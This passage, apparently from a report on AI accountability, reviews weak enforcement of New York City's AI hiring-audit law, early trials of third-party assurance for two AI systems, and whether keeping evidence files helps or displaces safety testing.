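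Enforcement was weak too. In December 2025, New York State's comptroller published an audit of the city department responsible for it, covering July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. Three-quarters of test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the department. The department's staff had a written enforcement workbook but didn't use it, much as Earnest's staff didn't issue the certificates its policy required. The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations.

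We can't tell from this evidence whether the law reduced discrimination. It did lead employers to disclose some information they would otherwise have kept private, and one employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in the city. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit audits to a public register and keep old ones available. Some employers had replaced their first audit with a newer one at the same web address, which made it harder to see what had changed. An employer can keep every audit in its own file, record how many applicants each one leaves out, and explain why it considers any tool exempt.

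### Early trials of third-party assurance

An audit like New York's examines results after a system is in use. Third-party assurance, a practice borrowed from accounting, also examines how people designed, built and managed the system, ideally from the start. In Kim and colleagues' method, a reviewer interviews everyone from managers to the people affected, collects data, code and documents, and rates each stage of the work on a four-point scale. The reviewer rates the process and its results separately.

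The researchers tried the method on two systems. One was a private company's tool for labelling business documents, which the company had already abandoned. Interviews with four employees revealed that managers had pushed for the project so they could show they were doing something with AI. The developers hadn't properly consulted the tool's intended users, and one employee described "building something that no one was asking for". An early review might have saved the company much of the cost.

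The other, still being tested, was a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. One of its users wanted to know how the model affected people's lives but had no way to find out. Three teams had worked on the model, and the same user found it hard to answer questions about work done long before. Written records from the time would have helped.

The researchers also interviewed six experts. Most thought the method was broadly sound, but one couldn't "fathom any organization that I worked with" agreeing to such a review. Three thought inconsistent judgements between reviewers could cause errors, while two others didn't see the method as prone to errors. The trials relied on interviews and did not collect the systems' data, performance results or documentation. The trials therefore show that interviews can uncover problems in how people manage a project, but provide little evidence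 about whether reviewers can verify an evidence file. They also had no comparison group, and nobody checked later whether the organisations had improved. The accounting firm PwC helped fund the work, and firms like it could profit from a market for AI assurance.

### Does paperwork displace safety?

The case against evidence files is that preparing them takes time and attention that could go into making systems safer. Managers may also treat a complete file as proof that a system is safe, and Kim and colleagues warn that organisations could use assurance mainly to look compliant.

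Records can discourage testing, because a company that never tests for a gap creates no evidence of one. New York's maximum fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. Wright and colleagues point out that a discrimination case can cost much more, so an employer might prefer to risk the fine.

These are good reasons to keep the file small and protect time for testing, but some safety work is impossible without records. Rite Aid's staff didn't log what happened after most face-recognition alerts, so the company couldn't calculate how often the system was wrong. The hypothetical eye clinic can test version 2.2 quickly only because it kept its earlier photographs and gradings. Not looking for problems is also a risky defence, since one of the allegations against Earnest was that it failed to test.

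A practical rule is to keep a record only if the law requires it or if someone could use it to make or check a decision. The clinic needs the camera results because they determine which photographs the system may score, but it probably doesn't need a ten-page statement of its values. Once a quarter, someone from outside the team could pick a claim from the clinic's website or a board report and trace it to the original data. If that takes weeks, the file is too hard to use, even if it looks complete.

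No direct evidence yet shows that organisations with better files cause less harm. Mukundan and colleagues say their proposal needs testing, and that producing more documents would not show that it works. A fair trial could assign some hospitals or employers to keep such a file and have outsiders trace its claims. It could then compare how many serious errors these organisations find and correct with the number at similar organisations that continue as before.
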